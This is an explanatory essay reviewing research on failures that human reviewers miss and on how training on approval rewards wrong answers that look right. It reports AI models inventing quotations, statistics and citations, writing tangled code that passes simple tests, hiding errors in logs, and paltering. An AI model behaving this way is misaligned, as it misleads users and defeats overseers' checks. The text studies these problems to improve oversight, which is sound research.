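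But an evaluator's suspicion can also mislead. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is now the best choice, with a true value of 1, but the evaluator judges it to be worth −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator judges it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt removes the evaluator's suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the behavior RLHF selects differs from the truly best behavior, it involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same state of affairs always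 looks the same to the evaluator.

The example assumes the evaluator's suspicion stays fixed. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between real and apparent value would vanish for an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. Real reviewers could get closer to this if they caught the agent hiding errors a few times, but to catch it they would have to check more than the log.

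### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

A developer who knows what an evaluator wrongly believed may still be able to learn from the rating. Lang and colleagues tested this by giving the learning algorithm the simulated evaluator's beliefs. In three of four test cases, the algorithm found the best behavior where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck.

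Suppose an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the ratings depend only on their average value, so an algorithm that fits the ratings perfectly can still infer that the user likes suppressed errors.

Lang and Forré later proposed a similar correction for evaluators' beliefs about individual features of the behavior. For example, a developer who knows that the evaluator believed the robot hand was holding the ball can treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator favors grasping.

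In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, although one piece contains one. These ratings contain no information about how the evaluator feels about security flaws, and a learning system could even infer that the evaluator likes them. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a flaw, reveals the evaluator's preference, even though the evaluator still misses the earlier flaw. So an evaluator doesn't have to catch every instance of a kind of failure, but does have to recognize at least one.

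The proposal is purely theoretical so far. Its exact form requires the developer to know both what the code contains and what the evaluator believes it contains, which is difficult when the evaluator has missed a failure. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to approximate both. This would fail wherever the models shared the evaluator's blind spots.

### Whether an expert would have helped

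Wentworth's three examples in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* pose different problems, and consulting an expert would have solved some better than others.

He first imagines asking a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as advertised, and he shares the plans online. People later work out that they can easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have told him this if he had asked.

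A weapons physicist would probably have asked whether the design could be used to make a bomb. But someone with a working generator and no thought of bombs has no reason to call a weapons physicist, and more testing would not give them one, because the generator does not explode in testing. A rule requiring a specialist to look for ways to misuse every new energy device would catch this problem, but only if someone had thought of the rule. It is also hard to say whether the design is a failure, since it did everything the user requested and fell short only of what he would have requested if he had thought about misuse.

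A medieval lord can get a warning and be unable to judge it. An enemy with slightly better technology runs water through a pile of dung, then mixes the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ritual lets people see distant places, perhaps to find holes in his defenses. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, even if they debate in front of him.

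An expert in gunpowder would know the answer, but the lord would have to be able to tell who is an expert. Wentworth argues that people who know little about software engineering cannot tell good engineers from bad ones, and that the same is true in most fields. He compares them to newspaper readers who notice that an article gets their own field badly wrong but still trust the next article.

The lord may be better off than Wentworth suggests, because he could burn a pinch of the powder at a distance. Wentworth admits the lord could experiment, but objects that he would be mixing explosives on instructions he does not understand from an AI he has no reason to trust. Those are reasons to be careful, but a very small test would still answer the question. Judging an AI's claim is harder when there is no quick, safe test, as when an AI adviser warns that a banking rule will cause a crisis in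 fifteen years.

Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal its harm. Wentworth says a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal it. Experts could still have helped, since doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and some objected to the fuel in the 1920s. They could warn of the danger but could not measure how much harm the exhaust would do.

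An evaluator scoring an AI-written retirement plan can check the arithmetic and ask an economist about the assumptions, but cannot know how the plan will turn out in twenty years. Even then, the result may be hard to interpret, because a sensible plan can lose money in an unforeseeable market crash.

For some questions, there may be no expert to ask. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems much more capable than people may defend safety claims with concepts people do not have, or with rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read. They do not claim that this has happened.

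Human experts have been wrong together before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and a layperson who consulted them would have been misled too. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually changed physicists' minds. The mistake did little harm, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

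Models can also notice things that people cannot. They can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognize that a file written by an AI agent is a test, even if the file has a harmless name. A human reviewer can read the whole text and still miss the clue, and more time or expertise probably wouldn't help. Another AI model might detect it, but the reviewer would then have to decide whether to believe that model.

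## How researchers measure failures that reviewers miss

A skeptic can reasonably ask how anyone knows about failures that nobody noticed. This question came up in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current ways of making AI safe, and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia argued that the cycle of testing and fixing had not failed yet, and that researchers could learn from experiments on existing systems instead of relying on theory. Wentworth, who wrote Doomimir's reply, granted that an argument based on hard-to-see failures might look suspicious. But he said the failures are hard to see because the tricks that work on human raters are the ones raters don't recognize. He then asked what experimental result would convince Simplicia that the cycle had already failed.

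Simplicia cited Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarize text. Once a model had drifted too far from its starting point, people liked its summaries less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Wentworth objected that the experiment still used human ratings as its final measure, so it could expose the reward model's errors but not the raters'. Catching the raters' errors requires a better measure than their ratings. Wentworth pointed to OpenAI research that used a weak AI model in place of the human rater, so that people could see where the rater was wrong. Experimenters can know the truth in such a test, but they have to hide it from the evaluator.

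Simplicia also reasoned by analogy that flawed ratings might make an AI system only slightly worse. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as no single wrong label is as common as the right one. That condition fails on any task where most evaluators approve the same wrong answer, so researchers need to know how mistakes are spread across tasks as well as how many there are.

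Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader version of the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They say nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They also argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them.

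That history is evidence about the problems OpenAI observed, but it does not show what happened to the problems OpenAI did not observe. Still, it is fair to ask for testable predictions, and the claim about human evaluators leads to two. If the claim is right, people who judge outputs with known faults will approve many of those outputs, and training on approval will make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested the second prediction. The objection still holds for failures that the experimenter cannot recognize either.

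### Four ways to count

The most direct method is to give evaluators outputs already labeled correct or incorrect and count the failures they accept. This works well for arithmetic. For harder material, someone has to decide what the right answer is, and that person may miss the same errors as the evaluators.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos and asked twelve people with teaching experience to score the same videos. One biology video wrongly said that DNA replicates during prophase I of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA replicates before meiosis begins. All twelve people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. If the average human score had been treated as the correct answer, the AI judge's valid objection would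 have counted as a mistake.

Dong and colleagues instead had one researcher decide the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The scores could therefore reflect errors the experts had missed, but the AI's comments may also have influenced the researcher. On a five-point scale, the AI's scores differed from the researcher's by 0.55 points on average, and from the experts' consensus by 0.85.

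Researchers can also plant mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in a piece of work to see whether reviewers find them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by checking it, but to spot an omission they have to know what should have been there. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to nearly everything would have scored well.

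Planted mistakes can also help estimate the number of real ones. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers about AI, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker caught 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. If it also catches 60% of real mistakes, the 60 papers contain about 263 / 0.6 = 438, and it missed about 175. If it catches only 30% of real mistakes, the papers contain about 877, and it missed more than 600. The estimate depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, and researchers can plant only mistakes they understand.

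A third method is to give the same outputs to non-experts and experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) did this with emotional-support messages written by language models. Participants recruited through Prolific looked for certain behaviors in the messages. The researchers compared the participants' majority vote with the judgment of two experts, measuring how often the participants detected a behavior the experts had confirmed and how often they correctly said a behavior was absent.

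Comparing expert and lay ratings measures missed failures only if both groups answer the same question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople judged chatbot answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions. The physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, usable and easy to understand the answers were. If laypeople trust an answer that physicians call inaccurate, they have probably missed a failure, but nobody asked them whether it was accurate. Even when the questions match, this method cannot count errors that the experts also miss.

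### Estimating errors from overlap

Researchers can estimate, without an answer key, how many errors two reviewers both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a report, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer finds half of all errors, then the 15 they found are half of the total, and the report contains 30. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and share m of them, the estimated total is

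N = n₁ · n₂ / m = 20 · 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so an estimated 5 remain. Now suppose the report contains 20 more errors that neither reviewer could recognize.

| | Without the extra errors | With the extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds | 20 | 20 |
| Second reviewer finds | 15 | 15 |
| Both find | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 30 |
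| Actual total | 30 | 50 |
| Estimated number unfound | 5 | 5 |
| Actual number unfound | 5 | 25 |

The extra errors do not change the estimate because they affect none of the numbers used to calculate it. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently, meaning that an error one finds is no easier than average for the other to find.

This assumption fails whenever the same errors are hard for both reviewers, even if none are impossible to recognize. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how closely AI reviewers agreed on which planted errors they detected in astrophysics papers. A correlation of 0 would mean that their detections coincided no more often than chance, and 1 that they detected exactly the same errors. The correlations between reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. In the example with 50 errors, the correlation between the two reviewers is about 0.36,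 near the middle of that range. So two reviewers whose detections overlap as much as those of these AI systems could easily leave 25 errors unfound when the calculation gives 5.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combined the results of programs that detect AI-written text to estimate how much of the web is written by AI. Two of the programs raised false alarms nearly independently on English pages written by people. They both flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But they tended to miss the same AI-written texts, with a correlation of 0.27 in one collection and 0.18 in another, which pushes the estimate of AI-written content too low. The researchers could measure this overlap only because they already knew which texts were written by AI.

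False alarms raise the overlap estimate. If the five errors that only the second reviewer reported turn out not to be errors, the estimated total falls from 30 to 20, which would leave no errors unfound. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects, notes that when only one side raises a criticism, the other side may have missed something or the criticism may be wrong.

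### Programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI coding agent's work to test how well people supervise it. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. In each of two rounds, the agent delivered one correct solution, one that failed the automatic checks, and one with a *silent defect*, a fault that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work in.

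Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in the unresolved cases as in the resolved ones, so their confidence would have been little help in identifying the faulty code.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those they did not realize what the evidence meant, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Counting those four cases as noticed lowers the miss rate from 61% to 55% (39 of 71).

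Some defects were much easier to find than others.

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who resolved it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
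| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final sort | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up a member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

All six failures were recognizable, since at least one participant resolved each of them, but other participants missed them. A majority vote would have approved the code that merged back-to-back classes, and Simplicia's argument about noisy labels fails in that situation.

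More skilled programmers resolved a larger share of their silent defects. The six self-described beginners resolved 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each defect they resolved and 5.8 minutes on each one they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing defects after finding them, so the difference does not prove that slower reviewing would have caught more.

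Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure may make people alert only briefly, but they call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people. Participants also resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so if the extra alertness had simply worn off, their rate should have returned to about that level. The drop to 9% suggests that chance or harder tasks played a part.

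### Experts checking an AI judge

Dong and colleagues also tested the twelve experts in *EduPanel* with seeded errors, which they put in the AI judge's scores, not in the videos. They changed some of the scores by at least two points on the five-point scale. The experts first scored every video on their own, then saw the AI's scores and explanations and rated how far they agreed with each one. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

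An expert counted as catching an altered score if they rated their agreement with it at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 44% of the altered scores on average, and gave equally low ratings to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four, meaning a video that deserved a 5 received a 1 or the reverse.

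The effect of the 10% false-alarm rate depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were altered. If only 50 of 1,000 scores were wrong and the experts' rates stayed the same, they would catch 22 of the wrong scores and object to 95 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified.

Dong and colleagues excluded altered scores if spotting them required knowledge from outside the video or if the experts' consensus was unclear, leaving 26 of the original 34. The screening made the test fair, but it also removed errors like the one about DNA replication. The catch rate would therefore probably be lower than 44% for videos whose mistakes only a subject specialist would notice.

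### Human checkpoints in social science

Other evidence suggests that human review can prevent many failures. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies from the research question to the draft paper. In 100 runs the AI worked without human checkpoints, and a panel of three experts found at least one critical failure in 72 of them. In another 100 runs, conventional code processed and analyzed the data, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Of these runs, 16 had at least one critical failure.

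Human checkpoints explain only part of the improvement, because the second arrangement also replaced AI-written code with conventional code. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes in 80 further runs, 20 for each combination. The failure rate was 70% with neither change, 45% with human checkpoints alone, 35% with conventional code alone, and 20% with both. Runs with checkpoints had five fewer failures when the code was AI-written and three fewer when it was conventional, and chance could account for either difference.

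A run also counted as a success if a person stopped it because of a serious flaw. This is a sensible way to score checkpoints, which are meant to stop bad work, but runs without checkpoints could not succeed this way. The failure rate also does not show whether people stopped some sound studies.

In one of the stopped runs, the AI tried to measure how a health insurance program in rural China affected inflammation by comparing rural and city residents. This method works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the program, and a standard statistical test showed that their trends already differed before the program began. The AI's early drafts understated the problem, but the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the study. That person had a clear written warning, unlike the programmers who faced silent defects.

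The expert panel decided by majority vote what counted as a failure. Flawed work would therefore count as a success if the person at the checkpoint and two of the three experts missed the flaw. The experiment supports the view that checkpoints reduce failures experts can recognize, but it cannot test whether checkpoints also reduce the ones they cannot.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

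The percentages in these experiments are imprecise. If the 71 silent defects were independent cases, 28 successes would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 29% to 51%. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks, so participants would have resolved 46% of the defects without the task on overlapping classes and 32% without the one on charges. The plausible ranges for 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 are about 29% to 71% and 0% to 41%, which overlap even before accounting for the same people contributing several cases.

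It is also unclear whether planted errors are easier or harder to catch than real ones. People can only plant errors they understand, and *EduPanel* kept only those the experts could check from the video. But Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to pass the automatic checks, which many real bugs would fail. Professional programmers reviewing code they know well might do better than the participants did on unfamiliar tasks, but they would also have much more code to read.

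People may also behave differently in an experiment. Some participants put in less effort because nothing important depended on the code. Others became suspicious after seeing which failures they had missed in the first round, feedback that ordinary reviewers rarely get. Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, and one said they had started to suspect a trap.

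Failures may also be rarer in real use than in *Looks Fine to Me*, where a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third failed visibly. This gave participants more reason to be careful than a reliable AI agent would. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one regular AI user said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. If many people do this, reviewers of mostly reliable AI systems could miss a larger share of failures than the participants did.

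Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying naturally occurring failures in larger software projects. Researchers could, for example, collect bugs that surfaced months after reviewers approved the code, and give the original code to new reviewers. These errors would clearly be realistic, but the collection would contain only bugs that someone eventually found.

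## Why training on approval favors wrong answers that look right

Training changes a model in response to its reviewers' verdicts, so the mistakes that reviewers miss affect the mistakes the model makes later. Errors that researchers plant in a program or a paper, by contrast, stay the same however often reviewers miss them.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% are visibly wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. Reviewers approve the right answers and the convincing wrong ones, and the developer discards the rest. Of every 100 answers, 70 remain, and 10 of those are wrong. The overall error rate has fallen from 40% to 14%, but the share of convincing errors has risen from 10% to 14%. Reviewers judge exactly as they did before, yet the share of errors they miss has risen from 25% (10 of 40) to 100%.

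The 14% figure applies only if the developer can throw answers away. A chatbot has to answer every request, so the result depends on whether the model can correct a wrong answer by trying again. Suppose the model always gets 60 of every 100 requests right and always gets the other 40 wrong. On those 40, three in four attempts are visibly wrong and one in four is convincing, which gives the same split of 60% correct, 30% visibly wrong and 10% convincingly wrong. If the model tries again until a reviewer approves, all 40 end with a convincing wrong answer.

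Training can go further than filtering because it changes how the model answers, whereas filtering only chooses among answers the model already gives. The model could learn to do the task better or to make the same errors harder to see.

| | Right | Visibly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| The developer discards rejected answers | 86% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
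| The model learns to get the visibly wrong answers right | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| The model learns to make the visibly wrong answers look right | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

A developer who watches only the approval rate cannot tell the last three rows apart. Real training probably produces a mixture of these changes, and the proportions depend on which change is easier to learn. Right answers usually look right, so answering correctly is a good way to win approval when the model is able to, but on requests beyond its ability, training can improve only how the answers look.

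Wentworth argued that training on approval can favor wrong answers that look right even if the model has no intention to deceive. If an invented statistic raises the score, training reinforces it just as it would an accurate one.

Several known features of answers raise their scores without necessarily making them better. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, cites Singhal and colleagues, who attribute much of the measured gain from training on preferences to longer answers. Raters and reward models also favor lists, bold text, links, emojis, and answers that match the user's views.

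### An experiment with two small models

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They used Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. Each model had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension tests whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question originally had four options, and three to five people working without a time limit had determined which was correct. The researchers kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, where each problem has 34 automatic tests on average, and a program counted as correct only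 if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One learned from human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest APPS tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

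For each task, evaluators then judged answers to 250 problems from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. For the questions, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

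| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

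Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects a change in how the wrong answers looked, not in which problems the model failed. The evaluators' 58.5% error rate is also worse than the 50% they could expect from tossing a coin.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people did not cause the result either.

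### How the trained models misled people

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, it invented quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The untrained version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its error, while the trained version argued consistently for its wrong answer. The trained version also chose real passages from the text that seemed to support the wrong answer, so an evaluator could check a quotation and still be convinced.

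The trained programming model wrote code that people found harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on tests, and the tests they wrote resembled the simple ones the model had learned to pass. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure let evaluators notice that it ignored one condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. Evaluators struggled to follow it and accepted it after it passed the three tests they wrote.

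Evaluators also tended to look for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of them, so this shortcut no longer worked.

The models were trained with a reward model or two fixed tests, and the people who later judged them had no part in that training. What the models learned also worked on these people and their new tests. This result differs from cases where a model exploits a flawed score and produces something that any reader would reject.

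Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using all the tests for programs and the gold labels for questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate rose much less than it did under training on approval. On the questions, evaluators often marked the new answers "unsure" because training had rewarded the right choice but not a persuasive explanation. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors convincing, but the comparison used a subset of only 160 problems.

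Wen and colleagues then tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on programs from ordinary RLHF. This is one detector on one model, but the result fits the idea that a model can make convincing errors without anything resembling an intention to mislead.

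### How far the result holds up

The evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They could search the passage for evidence but not read all of it. The people who set the gold labels had enough time and found the right answers. So most of these failures were recognizable, but the evaluators missed them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that careful people cannot detect. Hurried judgment is common, though. Wen and colleagues note that anonymous users who rate chatbots may spend only about a minute.

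*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, inspected the code and found that the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage.

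Under those conditions, neither the model nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer. Training could therefore improve the arguments but was unlikely to improve the answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then corrected the setup for one of the three cases, the question-answering task whose reward came from chatbot comparisons. Both models received the whole passage, a newer model (Llama 3.1) replaced Llama 2, and the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

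They also tried the newer model with the passages shortened again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of learned reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. This suggests the original result depended on several details of the setup. It does not settle whether the arguments became more convincing, because that can happen while accuracy stays flat.

In the programming case, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read, but they did not retrain the programming model.

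Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, with a reply from Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues argued that leaving out passages simulated real evaluators, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. The first defense is reasonable for the reward model, because hurried people do reward arguments they have not checked, but weaker for the model that answers the questions. A developer who wants correct answers would not deliberately train a model on questions it cannot answer, and Wen and colleagues' original paper did not mention that the passages were cut.

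Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their re-run, so nobody has shown people the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the corrected training. The model might have become both more accurate and more convincing when wrong, as in the example where filtering cut failures from 40% to 14% and all of the remaining failures were convincing. The re-run shows that training on approval can improve correctness when the model and the reward model have the information they need, but it is unknown how much the miss rate rises under those conditions.

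The corrected setup also cannot be used for some tasks. A developer can give a reward model the rest of a story, but not facts that nobody yet knows about a future AI system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that training directly on human feedback is not sufficient for hard-to-supervise tasks.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' own feedback, as distinct from feedback by paid annotators. They question whether this experiment measures how strongly those incentives act in normal training.

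### Misleading language and invented sources

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related pattern using a different method. It compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction score of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On Marketplace, one of the paper's tests, the trained model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words," unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Paltering is hard for an evaluator to catch by checking facts, because each statement can be accurate.

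Invented citations are easier to check, but checking them takes time. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some before post-training and some after various stages of it. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine source. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. These rates do not describe everyday use, because the question set deliberately includes many questions that have no real source.

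Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in the post-trained models and lowered it in the three models without post-training. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than Naboulsi's control, which asked for a longer answer but not for sources.

He then trained a simple scorer on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A hurried evaluator who counts sources without opening them would favor the same answers.

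The study does not prove that approval caused the fabrication. Models without post-training are poor at following instructions, so they might cite less because they ignore the request. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The AI judge that looked up the citations sometimes failed to find real works, which made some fabrication rates too high. He concludes that settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

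### When the learned reward and outside judges disagree

Researchers usually compare average scores to find out whether the learned reward has risen while the answers got worse. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) instead compared one saved version of a model with a later one on their individual answers to 64 requests. For each request, it measured the change in the reward model's score and in the helpfulness ratings from two outside AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The models being trained were about the size of GPT-2 (2019).

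The learned reward rose while the main judge's score fell in 127 of 1,920 comparisons, or 6.6%. In one comparison, for a request about tax software, the earlier answer named H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later answer recommended "UberTax" and described "LyftTax" as a tax helper. The learned reward rose, but one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

Other patterns were about as common. These are the 448 comparisons in which both the learned reward and the main judge's score changed.

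| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rose | 100 | 127 |
| Learned reward fell | 122 | 99 |

In another 748 comparisons neither score moved, and in 724 only one did. The two outside judges moved in opposite directions in 75 cases.

The judge's score fell 56% of the time when the learned reward rose and 45% of the time when the learned reward fell. In these runs, a higher learned reward therefore gave no reason to expect a better answer. That is a worse result for the reward model than the 6.6% figure suggests, but it also makes the 127 cases harder to interpret as a distinct kind of failure. If the two scores were unrelated, about 115 of the 448 comparisons would still have paired a higher learned reward with a lower judge's score. Each judge also rated each answer only once, and no human rated any.

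Reward rose while judgment fell most often in the setting with the strongest optimization, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model (37 of 256 comparisons, or 14.45%). Penalizing answers on which the reward model was uncertain lowered this rate to about 11%, but the difference could be due to chance. In 16 of 30 comparisons between saved versions, this pattern appeared in some individual answers but not in the average scores.

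Most people would notice that UberTax does not exist, so human review would catch this kind of failure if someone read the answer.

Developers can miss bad training data if they check only how often the reward model predicts people's choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the preference labels used in training. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed this standard accuracy score. Wu also secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so a developer could not have relied on them to catch the errors either.

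### When a program checks the answer

Developers train many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method a program checks the model's answer, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer earns no reward. The model can still exploit whatever the program fails to check.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from a program that ran two simple tests. The model learned to pass those tests without getting better at solving the problems. When the reward required passing all the tests, correctness improved and the miss rate rose much less, even though the model and the training method were the same.

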